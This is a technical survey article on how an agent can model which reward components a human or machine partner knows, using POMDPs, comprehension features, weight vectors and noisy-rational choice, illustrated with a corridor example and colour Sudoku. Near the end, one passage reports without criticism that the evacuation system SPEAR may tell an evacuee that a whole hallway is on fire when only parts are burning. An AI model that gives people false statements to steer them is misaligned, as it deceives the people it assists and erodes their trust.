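# Modelling a partner's reward understanding in partially observable decision problems

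## A partner who may not know the whole reward

Modelling a partner's reward understanding is a problem in the theory of automated decision-making. An agent shares a task with a partner, human or machine. Several separate things in the task add or subtract reward, and the partner may not know about all of them. The agent cannot directly observe what the partner knows, so it has to infer this from the partner's actions and then decide whether to explain something, test something or continue with the task.

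In *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019) had people play a variant of Sudoku with a robot, filling a six-by-six grid with coloured blocks. The person and the robot each fill the three rows on their own side, and neither may move a block once it is placed. No colour may appear twice in a row, and no block may touch another of the same colour, even at a corner. Participants in the study heard both rules beforehand, but suppose a careful player has understood the row rule and missed the rule about touching. She fills her first row with six different colours. In her second row she again uses each colour once, but places a red block diagonally next to a red one. The move is valid under the rules she knows, but it ruins the game for both players. Being more careful about the row rule won't help her avoid this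 mistake, but a one-sentence explanation of the other rule would.

The stakes can be higher than a lost game. Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2025), in *Single-shot policy explanation to improve task performance via semantic reward coaching*, take the case of someone in a burning building who can find the nearest exit but doesn't know where the fires are. An earlier version of that work, Tabrez, Leonard and Hayes (2021), in *One-shot Policy Elicitation via Semantic Reward Manipulation*, has a machine in the same position: a robot clearing a table is about to throw away everything on it, including the objects that aren't rubbish. The Sudoku player, the evacuee and the robot are all competent at pursuing the reward as they understand it, and each understanding has a hole in it. (People also blunder when they know all the rules, of course, and telling those blunders from missing knowledge is one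 of the harder parts of the problem.)

### Decision problems with a hidden part

The standard way to write down such a task is the Markov decision process, or MDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by four ingredients:

- a set of states, the ways the world can be (in the Sudoku game, every possible arrangement of blocks on the board);
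- a set of actions;
- a transition function T(s, a, s′), the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R(s, a), the immediate reward to expect from taking action a in state s.

"Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action for each state. The usual aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

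In an MDP, the decision-maker always sees the current state. A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) drops that assumption. It keeps the MDP's four ingredients and adds a set of possible observations and the probability of each observation, given the action taken and the state it led to. Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot navigating an office building with sensors so poor that a corridor sometimes looks like a corner. Because the robot can't be sure where it is, it has to choose its actions based on the probability of being in each possible location.

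That list of probabilities, one for every possible state, is the belief. One of their examples puts a robot in a row of four cells, with the goal in the third. The other three cells look identical, and each move goes the wrong way one time in ten. At the start the robot gives each of those three cells a probability of one third. It moves east twice and sees no goal either time. Its belief is now 0.100 for the first cell, 0.164 for the second and 0.736 for the fourth. The robot is probably at the east end, but if it kept only that best guess, it would not know how likely the guess was to be right, and so could not tell when to stop and ask for directions.

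When the uncertainty concerns a partner's reward understanding, the agent may see the whole board, and the hidden part of the state is what the partner knows. The agent's belief is then a probability distribution over what the partner might know. Much of the POMDP's appeal is that, as Kaelbling and colleagues point out, it makes no distinction between actions that change the world and actions that gather information. Stopping to ask a question takes time and walking forward may reveal a dead end, and the agent judges both by the reward it can expect in the end. It can judge telling the partner about a rule in the same way, since this moves no block but may still increase the expected reward.

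The last basic tool is inverse reinforcement learning, which Ng and Russell defined in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) as the problem of extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress two difficulties. Several reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, and inferring a reward requires a model of how behaviour comes from reward, which is complicated for human beings. Both difficulties also apply to an agent that already knows the true reward and wants to learn how much of it its partner knows, rather than to learn the reward itself.

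### Who knows the reward

In the core case for modelling reward understanding, the agent knows the reward and the partner may not. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes require the agent in their reward-coaching system to have a complete specification of the true reward. The 2025 paper on evacuation calls the two sides "expert" and "novice". Because the agent knows the true reward R, it can define a gap exactly, as anything in R that is missing from the version the partner acts on.

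Assuming that the agent knows every component of the reward is a strong condition. An agent that lacks a component will mistake a better-informed partner for a confused one, and may "correct" a view that was right. The condition is harmless for a board game with written rules, but in a burning building it requires someone to have told the agent where all the fires are.

Sometimes the partner knows the reward and the agent does not. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, call this the value alignment setting, in which a person and a machine try to maximise a reward that only the person knows, and the machine infers it as they interact. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues formalise this setting in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). As *Zero-Shot Assistance in Sequential Decision Problems* (2022) notes,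 a machine cannot automate a task until it has learned or elicited the reward. Sanneman and Shah would like the person to teach the machine by choosing the actions that best convey the reward. To do this well, the person has to keep track of the machine's understanding of the reward. Sanneman and Shah doubt that people can always do that unaided, so they want the machine to show the person what it currently understands.

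In some tasks, each side knows only part of the reward. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes leave this case for future work, asking whether two agents with complementary reward functions could build a better joint one from each other's feedback. On the Sudoku board, for example, the robot might know only the row rule and the person only the rule about touching. If the person passes over a red block that the row plainly needs, she may be confused, or she may know something the robot doesn't. When the agent knows the full reward, only the partner can be missing part of it, but here either of them can, so the same move is evidence for both possibilities.

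### Two rewards in a corridor

A very small task can show how a partner's knowledge of the reward may differ from the actual reward. The task flattens a grid example from Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes into a single row. In the original grid, one corner gives a reward of 10 and another gives 100.

In this example, the partner starts in the middle of a corridor of five cells and moves one cell left or right at a time. Moves always succeed. Entering the left end gives a reward of +10 (component r1), and entering the right end gives +100 (component r2). Reaching either end finishes the task. The discount factor is just below 1, which gives a partner heading for one end a reason to go straight there, but the effect is small enough to ignore in the calculations. The agent knows both reward components, sees every move and can speak to the partner.

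We can write each knowledge state, meaning a complete hypothesis about what the partner knows, as a pair of digits. The first is 1 if the partner knows about r1 and 0 if not, and the second works the same way for r2. For now, we assume that a partner who knows about a component also knows its true value and wants it.

| Knowledge state (r1, r2) | The task as the partner sees it | Where a sensible partner goes | What the team earns |
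|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | nothing at either end | no reason to prefer either way | 10 or 100, by luck |
| (1,0) | +10 on the left | left | 10 |
| (0,1) | +100 on the right | right | 100 |
| (1,1) | +10 on the left, +100 on the right | right | 100 |

The last column uses the true reward in every row, because the partner's knowledge affects where the partner walks but not the reward at either end. A partner in state (0,0) who wanders to the right-hand end still earns the team 100, without knowing the reward was there. A partner in state (1,0) walks to the left-hand end and collects 10, the best reward they know of. The regret of that choice, meaning the reward lost compared with the best available choice, is 90.

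A partner in state (0,1) does not know about the reward of 10, but the team loses nothing because the partner already knows about the 100. Gaps in knowledge do not always reduce the team's reward, so an agent that tried to close every gap would sometimes communicate needlessly. State (1,0) is worse for the team than state (0,0), even though the partner knows more. If a partner who knows nothing ends up at each end of the corridor equally often, the team averages 55, whereas a capable partner who knows only about the 10 always goes to the wrong end and the team gets 10.

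### Existence, size and wanting

The pairs cover only one kind of ignorance, which is not knowing that a reward component exists. Three partners might all turn left in the corridor for different reasons. The first has never heard of the reward on the right. The second knows about it but believes it is worth 5. The third knows it pays 100 and still prefers whatever is on the left. Only the first belongs in state (1,0).

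Sanneman and Shah's proposed tests of reward understanding distinguish knowing which features affect the reward from knowing how much each one matters. In one test, people pick from a list the features they think the robot's reward depends on, then give each chosen feature a relative weight, so a person can pick the right features but weight them wrongly.

Kraske, Saksena and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search*, assume that the user knows the features of the reward and differs from the algorithm only over their weights. They write the reward as a weighted sum, R(s, a) = φᵀβ(s, a), where β lists the features and φ their weights. In their example, a dispatcher has two people to send to three places with faulty heating or cooling. A fault left for three time steps carries a penalty of 250 at location 1 and 125 at each of the others.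 The algorithm sends both people to location 1, but an imagined user would send one of them to location 2. Kraske and colleagues then look for the smallest change in the weights that would make the user's plan at least as good as the algorithm's. They find a weight of 0.68 on location 1, with the others almost unchanged. Such a user knows that the penalty at location 1 exists and is the largest of the three, but puts it at about 170 instead of 250.

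A partner who wants something different may not have made a mistake that needs correcting. Mangin, Roncone and Scassellati (2017), in *How to be Helpful?*, use a POMDP for a robot that helps a person assemble furniture, for example by holding a table leg while the person drives in the screws. The hidden state includes the user's preferences about when and where the robot should help. A user who would rather hold the leg themselves hasn't misunderstood the task, and a good helper adapts. Dragan (2017), in *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action*, models the general case as a two-player game in which each player has their own reward function and may not know the other's. Some drivers are more aggressive than others, so an automated car has to estimate a driver's style to predict what they will do when it merges, but it doesn't check the driver's reward function against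 a correct one.

Both kinds of model infer something hidden about a reward from what a person does, and the mathematics can look nearly identical, but the agent should use the results differently. If the person has a private preference, the agent should pursue it or at least plan around it. If the person doesn't fully know a shared reward, the agent's goal stays the same, but it has a reason to inform them. An agent that mistakes ignorance for preference will help the person reach the +10, while one that mistakes preference for ignorance will explain the task to someone who already understands it.

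The estimated weight in the dispatch example, 0.68, could be used in two ways. Kraske and colleagues use it to write an explanation for the user, assuming that the algorithm's weights are right. They also remark that the same procedure could be used to change the algorithm's weights, if the system ought to follow the user's view of the objectives.

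## Representing what the partner knows as hidden state variables

The pairs of digits in the corridor are a small version of a representation that Tabrez and colleagues introduced in 2019 for their Sudoku-playing robot. In their system, Reward Augmentation and Repair through Explanation (RARE), one part estimates which reward components the partner knows about, another selects at each step whether to continue the task or interrupt, and a third determines what to say.

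RARE bases its estimate on simulated partners, each with a policy that maximizes one version of the reward the real partner might have in mind. Each policy has a hidden Markov model, which gives the probability of a sequence of moves when the state behind them may be hidden. The agent uses these models to compare how well each simulated partner accounts for the real partner's moves. The agent uses a POMDP to decide when to interrupt. Its observation is the simulated partner that fits best, and its hidden variables describe what the real partner knows.

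### World features and comprehension features

Each state in this POMDP combines two lists, W and C. W holds what Tabrez and colleagues call world features, which are ordinary facts about the task, such as coordinates on a grid. C = (r1, r2, …, rn) holds one comprehension feature for each of the n reward components, which is true if the partner knows about that component and false if not. One complete setting of C is a knowledge state.

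In the corridor, W needs only the number of the partner's cell, counting from 1 at the left end to 5 at the right. The state (3; 1,0) therefore describes a partner in the middle cell who knows about the 10 on the left but not the 100 on the right. The model contains four copies of the middle cell:

| State | What the agent sees | Partner's next move | State if the agent first mentions the +100 |
|---|---|---|---|
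| (3; 0,0) | partner in cell 3 | left or right | (3; 0,1) |
| (3; 1,0) | partner in cell 3 | left | (3; 1,1) |
| (3; 0,1) | partner in cell 3 | right | (3; 0,1) |
| (3; 1,1) | partner in cell 3 | right | (3; 1,1) |

A physical move changes only the cell, so a partner who steps left from (3; 1,0) arrives at (2; 1,0), while a communicative action changes only a digit. In RARE, telling the partner about a component directly sets that component's comprehension feature to true. This is optimistic, because people don't always take in what they are told, but a modeller could give the message some probability of failing.

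The state includes the partner's knowledge because, in joint work, the partner's moves are part of how the world changes, and RARE's transition function includes them. If the state were just "cell 3", a partner who had arrived from cell 4 would be more likely to continue left than one who had arrived from cell 2. The next state would then depend on the history as well as the present, violating the Markov property. When the state also includes the comprehension features, the agent can predict the partner's behaviour from the cell and those features' digits, without knowing the earlier moves.

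### How quickly the states multiply

Each new component doubles the number of knowledge states, because the partner may or may not know about it. With n components there are 2ⁿ knowledge states, and the model needs a copy of every world state for each of them. The last column of this table uses a grid of 40 by 40 cells, an example size from Tabrez and colleagues' 2025 paper on evacuation.

| Components | Knowledge states | States in the five-cell corridor | States in a 1,600-cell grid |
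|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 20 | 6,400 |
| 3 | 8 | 40 | 12,800 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 1,638,400 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 5,242,880 | 1,677,721,600 |

The number of simulated partners also grows exponentially, because RARE's procedure for composing explanations requires a policy trained on every subset of the reward components. A task with 20 components would need more than a million trained policies before the partner made its first move. Tabrez and colleagues acknowledge that RARE easily becomes intractable once the reward function is non-trivial.

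An agent that can see the physical task can avoid some of this work. *Efficient Model Learning for Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (Nikolaidis, Gu and colleagues, 2014) uses a mixed-observability Markov decision process, a kind of POMDP that separates visible from hidden variables and keeps a belief over only the hidden ones. For the grid with 10 components, the agent would track 1,024 probabilities instead of 1.6 million. It would still have to plan for every combination of cell and knowledge, and each additional component would still double the number of probabilities.

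In the Sudoku game, Tabrez and colleagues avoided the problem by using only three comprehension features: the row rule, the rule about touching, and victory. That gives eight knowledge states. They also fixed the board layout in advance to reduce the number of positions the game could reach.

This was possible because the number of components is partly the modeller's choice. A single feature covers the row rule for all six rows. Using a separate feature for each row would bring the total to eight features and 256 knowledge states, most of them describing people who are unlikely to exist, such as a player who knows that colours can't repeat in the second row but doesn't know this about the fifth.

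### What a smaller model gives up

Tabrez and colleagues suggest several ways to shrink the model, and each one stops the agent from noticing something.

The agent can assume in advance that the partner knows certain things. If it assumes she knows the row rule because someone explained it to her before the game, the eight knowledge states drop to four. But if she misunderstood the explanation, none of the remaining states represents this, and the agent will have to attribute her mistakes to one of the remaining features. Assigning a high probability, such as 95%, to her knowing the rule allows for a misunderstanding but keeps all eight states. It can only help the agent decide which ones to consider first.

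State abstraction reduces the other factor in the product, the number of world states, by merging states that are similar enough to treat as one. In *Improving Human-Robot Interaction through Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Tabrez and Hayes plan to do this by analysing the graph of connections between states, and they accept the loss of fine detail. In the corridor, merging the three middle cells would cut the model from 20 states to 12. But the partner's first step to the left would then fall within the merged cell and no longer register as a change of state. The agent would learn which way the partner was heading only when the partner reached an end of the corridor, when the task would already be over.

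The agent can also consider fewer versions of the reward. It could assume, for example, that the partner is missing at most two of 20 components. That leaves one knowledge state with nothing missing, 20 with one component missing and 190 with two, for a total of 211 instead of 1,048,576. This restriction seems worthwhile for a partner who has had some training, but a complete beginner might be missing ten components.

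Grouping several rewards into one component also reduces the number of versions, as with the row rule, but then the agent can't represent partial knowledge of the group. For example, the rule about touching applies at corners as well as sides, and a player may have remembered only the sides. Her comprehension feature can only be true or false, so it can't represent that she knows part of the rule.

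The running time of SPEAR, the evacuation system built by Tabrez and colleagues, grew only linearly with the number of predicates, the phrases it can use to describe parts of the building. Tabrez and colleagues conclude that reducing the state space matters more than limiting the predicates. Their result shows that a larger vocabulary can be manageable, but predicates are not comprehension features, and n comprehension features still produce 2ⁿ knowledge states.

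### Weights instead of true or false

A comprehension feature records whether the partner knows about a reward, but not how large the partner thinks it is. *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency* (Lee, Simmons and Admoni, 2024) represents the size directly. In its delivery task, a robot teaches a person how it trades off crossing mud, recharging its battery and taking an action. The true weights are proportional to −3, 3.5 and −1. Each hypothesis about the person's understanding is another set of three weights. Someone who thinks crossing mud carries the same penalty as an ordinary action would have −1 as the first weight.

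Lee and colleagues then scale every set of weights so that the squares of its entries add up to 1, which makes each hypothesis a point on a sphere of radius 1. The true weights become roughly −0.64, 0.74 and −0.21. They scale the weights because multiplying them all by the same positive number doesn't change which behaviour is best, so the person's behaviour can't reveal the overall scale. The scaling also excludes the case where every weight is zero, in which any behaviour would be optimal.

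With only two components, the sphere becomes a circle, and most of the corridor's knowledge states are points on it. A partner who knows about both rewards is at about (0.10, 0.995), one who knows only about the 10 is at (1, 0), and one who thinks the right-hand reward is worth 5 is at about (0.89, 0.45). But the model cannot represent a partner who knows about neither reward, and so has the most to learn, because the weights would be (0, 0) and no scaling can move that point onto the circle.

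The exclusion did no harm in the experiment by Lee and colleagues because they told participants the reward features at the start. They also assume that the person knows everything else about the task. If an agent has to find out whether its partner has heard of the mud penalty, a weight of zero could mean either that the partner hasn't heard of it or that the partner knows mud is on the list of reward features but believes it is harmless. Both partners would behave the same way, but one might need a longer explanation.

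Using weights avoids listing 2ⁿ combinations, since each hypothesis is n numbers, but there are infinitely many hypotheses. Lee and colleagues therefore approximate the belief with a particle filter, which keeps a limited set of sample hypotheses and gives each one a probability. Their tasks had three reward features each. Size is still a problem, because covering the surface of possible weights evenly takes many more samples as the number of features grows.

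### A few types of partner

The agent could also infer which of a few known types of partner it is working with, without modelling the components. Nikolaidis and colleagues learned these types from data. In one of their tasks, a person places screws in three positions and a robot drills them. Eighteen people each demonstrated their preferred order three times, swapping roles with the robot.

An algorithm then sorted the 54 sequences into groups according to which action tended to follow which. To choose the number of groups, Nikolaidis and colleagues used the Bayesian information criterion, a score that improves as a model fits the data better and worsens with each extra parameter. They tried from two to ten groups, and two scored best. People in one group wanted all the screws placed before any drilling, while people in the other wanted each screw drilled as soon as it was in place. The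 sorting agreed with an expert's labels 96.5% of the time on average. The researchers then used inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function for each group.

The hidden variable in the resulting model has only two values, however many features the rewards contain. This greatly simplifies the model, but it relies on the observation that people working in teams follow only a few high-level strategies. Finding two groups among 18 people doing a simple task only modestly supports that observation. The search for the number of groups also started at two, so it could not have shown that one was enough.

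These types describe what people prefer the robot to do, and neither is mistaken. An agent could apply the same method to reward understanding by grouping the games of novice Sudoku players, hoping that those who had missed the rule about touching would end up together. The method would still assign an existing type to a player whose gap nobody in the data had. The types also have no labels for the missing component, so the agent would have to compare a type's learned reward with the true one to find out what to explain.

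### Three ways to be wrong about a reward

A partner may miss a component of the reward, get its size wrong, or imagine a reward or penalty that does not exist. Anyone who has played ordinary Sudoku could easily make the third mistake in the coloured-block version, which has no rule about columns. A player who made it would refuse to put a red block below another red one even when the move was legal and necessary.

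Tabrez and colleagues state that RARE estimates only missing rewards. Three partners in the corridor illustrate how an agent built this way handles other errors. Ana does not know about the reward of 100 on the right. Ben knows about it but thinks it is worth 5. Carla knows it is worth 100 but believes cell 4 contains a trap with a penalty of 200. All three turn left from the middle cell, and the knowledge state (1,0) fits all three best.

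This diagnosis is correct for Ana but wrong for Ben. If the agent says that the reward on the right is 100, however, the explanation also corrects Ben's error. Carla already knew this and keeps walking left. The agent has now marked her as fully informed, so it expects her to turn round, and its model cannot explain why she doesn't.

| Representation | Missing component (Ana) | Wrong size (Ben) | Imagined reward or penalty (Carla) |
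|---|---|---|---|
| RARE's comprehension features | yes | no | no |
| Weights scaled to length 1 | yes, as a weight of zero, unless every component is missing | yes, except for overall scale | only if the list includes a feature for the trap |
| Types learned from data | only if earlier partners showed it in their behaviour | only if earlier partners showed it in their behaviour | only if earlier partners showed it in their behaviour |

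The weight model can include Carla if the modeller adds a third feature, "enters cell 4", with a true weight of zero. Her own weight for it would be −200 before scaling. A model with comprehension features can also include her if the agent adds a feature that is true when the partner believes in the trap, but this doubles the number of knowledge states again. In both cases, someone has to anticipate the mistake, and there is no limit to the false beliefs a partner could hold.

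A method that learns types by grouping people who move alike will put Ana, Ben and Carla in the same type, because their moves are identical, and fit one reward function to all three. More data from the same corridor won't separate them. The other two representations can keep the competing explanations separate even before the agent has evidence to choose between them, provided the list of explanations is right.

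The most flexible published option is SPEAR, by Tabrez and colleagues. They write the partner's reward after an explanation as R_updated(s) = R_init(s) + U(s), where R_init is the partner's reward before the explanation and U(s) is a correction that can take any value in each state s. The correction is +100 at the right-hand end for Ana, +95 there for Ben, and +200 in cell 4 for Carla. This form can represent all three errors, but it requires one number for every state.

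Even when a correction can be written in the model, the agent still has to find it, and to calculate U it first needs an estimate of R_init. In the simulated evacuations, the person had explored the building and discovered some of its exits, and fires then broke out in places the person didn't know about. The agent had to work out which exits the person knew. The person's gaps in knowledge were like Ana's, so the simulations don't test whether the system can recognise gaps like Carla's.

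SPEAR can deliberately create an imagined penalty. In one example, the agent tells the evacuee that the centre hallway is on fire, although only parts of it are burning. The evacuee then believes in some fires that don't exist, but still takes the best route out. An agent that kept only RARE's comprehension features could not record what its own advice had led the evacuee to believe.

### When the agent doesn't have the full list

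Each of these models assumes that the agent knows something from the start. In RARE and SPEAR, the agent knows the complete true reward, and SPEAR also requires the partner to take its phrases as referring to the same parts of the building as the agent does. In the delivery task, the robot teaches its own reward, so it can hardly be wrong about it. Nikolaidis and colleagues don't assume a single true reward, but they do assume a list of features from which to build a reward for each type. An agent that used their types for coaching would still need a true reward to judge whether a type was mistaken.

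Even when the reward is correct, the list of components may not divide it the way the partner does, as with the player who remembers half of the rule about touching. Each version of the reward also needs a link to behaviour, and RARE gives each one a policy. A Sudoku player who knows every rule can fill an empty row with six colours in 720 different orders. Unless the policy spreads its probability over all the equally good choices, some of those orders will wrongly count as evidence that the player doesn't know a rule.

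*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) relaxes that link. Its hidden variable is the person's goal, drawn from a fixed set, but each goal has several policies. The robot averages over these policies to estimate how likely an action is under that goal. For reward understanding, each knowledge state could also have several policies, so that a legal but unusual way of filling a row would not lower the estimate of the player's understanding.

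Other recent work fixes the form of the reward but allows a vast number of possibilities. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), an assistant helps a person build a house in the video game Minecraft without seeing the plan. There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, roughly the number of combinations that 1,329 comprehension features would give. The assistant can still infer something about the plan from the person's actions because houses have a regular structure. A large number of knowledge states may also be manageable if most of them are very unlikely and the agent can ignore those. But the rules of a game or the hazards in a building may have less structure than a house.

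Two systems from 2025 work without a fixed list. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to propose goals from what a person says and does. If someone asks for a sweet, healthy breakfast and fetches oats and fruit, the candidates might be fruit oatmeal and a parfait. The system scores each candidate, drops those that no longer fit and adds new ones as the person cooks.

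*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) models this kind of system formally as an open-universe assistance game. The hidden part of the game's state is a set of goals in ordinary language, and the set can change in size. For example, a shopper begins with "buy cake ingredients", then settles on a vanilla cake for 12, and later adds that it must contain no dairy. The reward is the number of current goals that the agent satisfies. Exact inference in this model is intractable, and Ma and colleagues do not claim that their approximation finds the best answer or settles on a stable one.

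Both systems drop the assumption that the agent knows the true reward, because they are designed to infer what the person wants. This makes them unsuitable for coaching as they stand, since an agent that does not know the true reward has no grounds for calling "no dairy" a misunderstanding. But an agent could keep its known reward and add only to its list of the partner's possible mistakes. If a Sudoku player kept refusing to repeat colours down a column, a language model might generate the hypothesis that she believed in a column rule, and the agent could add it to the list during the game.

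To compare a hypothesis suggested in this way with the others, the agent needs a policy for it that predicts, for example, how someone who believed in a column rule would fill the next row. For a simple rule on a small board, the agent could compute this policy while the player was thinking. The more serious risk is that, with an open list of hypotheses, the agent could easily explain any careless move by attributing a new false belief to the player, so it would also need a reason to prefer the explanations it started with.

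## Turning the partner's actions into evidence

When a Sudoku player places a red block diagonally next to another red one, the agent gains some evidence about what she knows. How much depends on two probabilities: how likely the move would be if she knew the rule about touching, and how likely it would be if she didn't. An observation model supplies such a probability for every knowledge state, and the agent can build one by simulating partners:

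1. Choose a knowledge state and take out of the true reward every component that a partner in that state doesn't know about.
2. Solve the task as if the remaining components were the whole reward.
3. Turn the solution into a policy that gives every available action a probability, including the bad ones.
4. Look up the probability of each move the partner actually made, and multiply these probabilities together.

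The product is the likelihood of that knowledge state, meaning the probability of the observed moves if the partner were in it. The agent computes this likelihood for every knowledge state and compares them.

Rafferty, LaMar and Griffiths (2012), in *Inferring learners' knowledge from observed actions*, applied the same procedure to people who knew the goal but could be wrong about what their actions did. In their experiment, 25 people learned to steer a spaceship to a known destination with buttons whose effects they had to discover. Each hypothesis was a set of beliefs about the buttons, and the model computed how probable each person's planned button presses were under each set. The model's best guess matched what the person had said about the buttons in 73% of the flight plans. When a plan fitted several sets of beliefs, the model tended to give them similar probabilities, which a single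 best guess would have hidden. *Inferring learners' knowledge from their actions* (2015), a later journal article on the model, reports that it recovered people's beliefs about as accurately as human observers did.

Suppose that a partner in the corridor who has a reason to go one way does so nine times in ten, and that a partner in state (0,0) goes each way half the time.

| Knowledge state (r1, r2) | Probability of one step left | Probability of two steps left |
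|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| (1,0) | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| (0,1) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| (1,1) | 0.1 | 0.01 |

A partner who knows only about the 10 is nine times as likely to take one step left as a partner who knows about both rewards, and 81 times as likely to take two. (The columns don't add up to 1, because each entry is the probability of the moves, not of the knowledge state.) With these probabilities, no number of steps will show whether a partner who knows about the 100 also knows about the 10.

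### Allowing for slips

A policy that always picks the best action gives every other action a probability of zero. If the agent used such a policy to interpret its partner's actions, one mistaken step left by a partner who knew about both rewards would reduce the likelihood of the partner's true knowledge state to zero, and no later move could raise it.

The usual remedy is the noisy-rational choice rule, also called the Boltzmann rule. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, use it to link a person's actions to the weights in that person's reward. With a knowledge state k in place of the weights, it becomes:

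P(a | s, k) ∝ exp(β Q_k(s, a))

Q_k(s, a) is the discounted reward that a partner in knowledge state k can expect from taking action a in state s and choosing the best actions from then on. To get the probability that the partner takes action a, the agent divides exp(β Q_k(s, a)) by the sum of the same expression over all available actions. The number β sets how reliably the partner picks the better action. At β = 0 the partner chooses at random, and as β goes to infinity, the probability that it chooses the best action approaches 1.

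Under this rule, the more expected reward a mistake loses, the less likely the partner is to make it. The odds between two actions are exp(β × the difference in their Q values), so doubling β squares the odds. A partner who favours one direction over another with odds of 9 to 1 would then favour it with odds of 81 to 1.

The size of the rewards therefore matters, which causes a problem in the corridor. A partner who first steps the wrong way can still turn round, so the mistake only delays the reward. With a discount factor of 0.99, the delay lowers the discounted return by about 0.2 for a partner in state (1,0) and about 2 for a partner in state (1,1). With a β of about 11, the partner in state (1,0) goes the right way nine times in ten, but the partner in state (1,1) goes the wrong way only once in a few billion moves. An agent that used this β for every partner would treat one absent-minded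 step as overwhelming evidence of ignorance. The table avoids this by giving both partners the same error rate, which amounts to using a β ten times smaller for the partner who expects the larger reward.

Researchers often leave β out, which amounts to setting it to 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) tested whether this matters, using simulated people in small grid worlds. When the simulated person made many mistakes, a learner that assumed β = 1 inferred the reward much less accurately than one that estimated β from data.

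Overestimating β did more harm than underestimating it. If a person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones whatever β the learner assumes, but if they do make one, the likelihood of the true reward falls exponentially as the assumed β rises. Ghosal and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the low side when there is no good estimate.

This is sound advice for a learner that can keep collecting data, but a coach may have less time. If the agent in the corridor halves β, one step left favours (1,0) over (1,1) by only 3 to 1. The agent needs to see two steps to reach 9 to 1, and by then the partner is already at the left-hand end.

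An agent can measure β beforehand instead of guessing it. Ghosal and colleagues give the person a reward that both sides know, collect some choices, and pick the β that makes those choices most probable. In their experiments, five responses to each of four practice rewards were enough to improve the later inference. The method also helped when people's errors were systematic and didn't follow the noisy-rational rule. For coaching, the practice reward has to be simple enough that nobody can misunderstand it. Otherwise the agent would mistake a gap in knowledge for carelessness and set β too low.

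The rule also needs a state s, and the partner may not see the same state as the agent. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) handles this by making the choice depend on both the actor's goal and beliefs about the world, and inferring the two together. In the corridor, everything relevant except the rewards is visible, so the agent can use the actual cell as s.

The partner doesn't have to be human. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) applies a simpler version of the rule to a language model, comparing actions only by the value of the state each leads to next. The researchers adjust those values until the model's actual choices are as probable as possible under the rule. The rule can be fitted to any partner that makes choices, but a good fit doesn't prove that the partner chooses by weighing rewards.

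### RARE's family of hidden Markov models

RARE carries out the four-step procedure with one hidden Markov model for each candidate reward. Tabrez and colleagues combine the policy for that reward with the task's dynamics to get the probability of moving between each pair of states. The model also requires a probability for each starting state and for each observation in each state. An observation is the effect of the partner's latest action. Together, these probabilities give the likelihood of a whole sequence of moves.

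The corridor example would have four models. The agent sees every cell, so it always knows the partner's position, and each model's likelihood is just the product of the step probabilities in the table.

The likelihoods then have to enter RARE's POMDP, where the observation oᵢ means that the i-th hidden Markov model fits best. Tabrez and colleagues propose this rule for the probability of each observation:

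P(oᵢ | s) = exp(P(T | oᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(P(T | oⱼ))

T is the partner's observed sequence of moves, and s is a state of the POMDP, including the comprehension features. The formula is a softmax, which turns a list of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. Here the scores are the likelihoods themselves, which causes a problem.

A likelihood lies between 0 and 1, so its exponential lies between 1 and e, about 2.72. One candidate reward can therefore gain at most a factor of e over another, even if the partner's moves were certain under the first and impossible under the second. The next table applies the rule to two left steps and compares it with dividing each likelihood by the sum of the likelihoods.

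| Knowledge state | Likelihood of two left steps | Share under the printed rule | Likelihood divided by the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0.25 | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| (1,0) | 0.81 | 0.405 | 0.750 |
| (0,1) | 0.01 | 0.182 | 0.009 |
| (1,1) | 0.01 | 0.182 | 0.009 |

The moves favour (1,0) over (1,1) by 81 to 1, but the printed rule reduces this to about 2.2 to 1. The rule gives the same ratio after a single left step, because 0.9 − 0.1 equals 0.81 − 0.01, so the second step adds no evidence.

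The problem grows with longer sequences, because every extra move pushes all the likelihoods towards zero and their exponentials towards 1. For example, suppose a Sudoku player fills an empty row with six different colours. If she knows the row rule and chooses evenly among the legal colours, her particular order has a probability of 1 in 720. If she knows only the rule about touching, she can give each block any colour except its neighbour's, and the same order has a probability of 1 in 18,750. The row is 26 times as likely from a player who knows the row rule, but the printed rule gives odds of only about 1.001 to 1, so an agent using it would learn almost nothing from watching her fill the row.

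A softmax works better with scores that can differ by any amount, and log-likelihoods are the obvious choice. Since exp(log P) = P, the rule would then divide each likelihood by the total, as in the last column of the table, and the odds would be the full 81 to 1. Tabrez and colleagues write that they want the estimate for each reward to be proportional to the likelihood that it produced the behaviour. Using log-likelihoods does this, so the printed formula may be missing a logarithm.

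If the aim is to make the agent cautious, one better way is to halve the log-likelihoods before exponentiating them. This would turn 81 to 1 into 9 to 1, and further moves would still add evidence.

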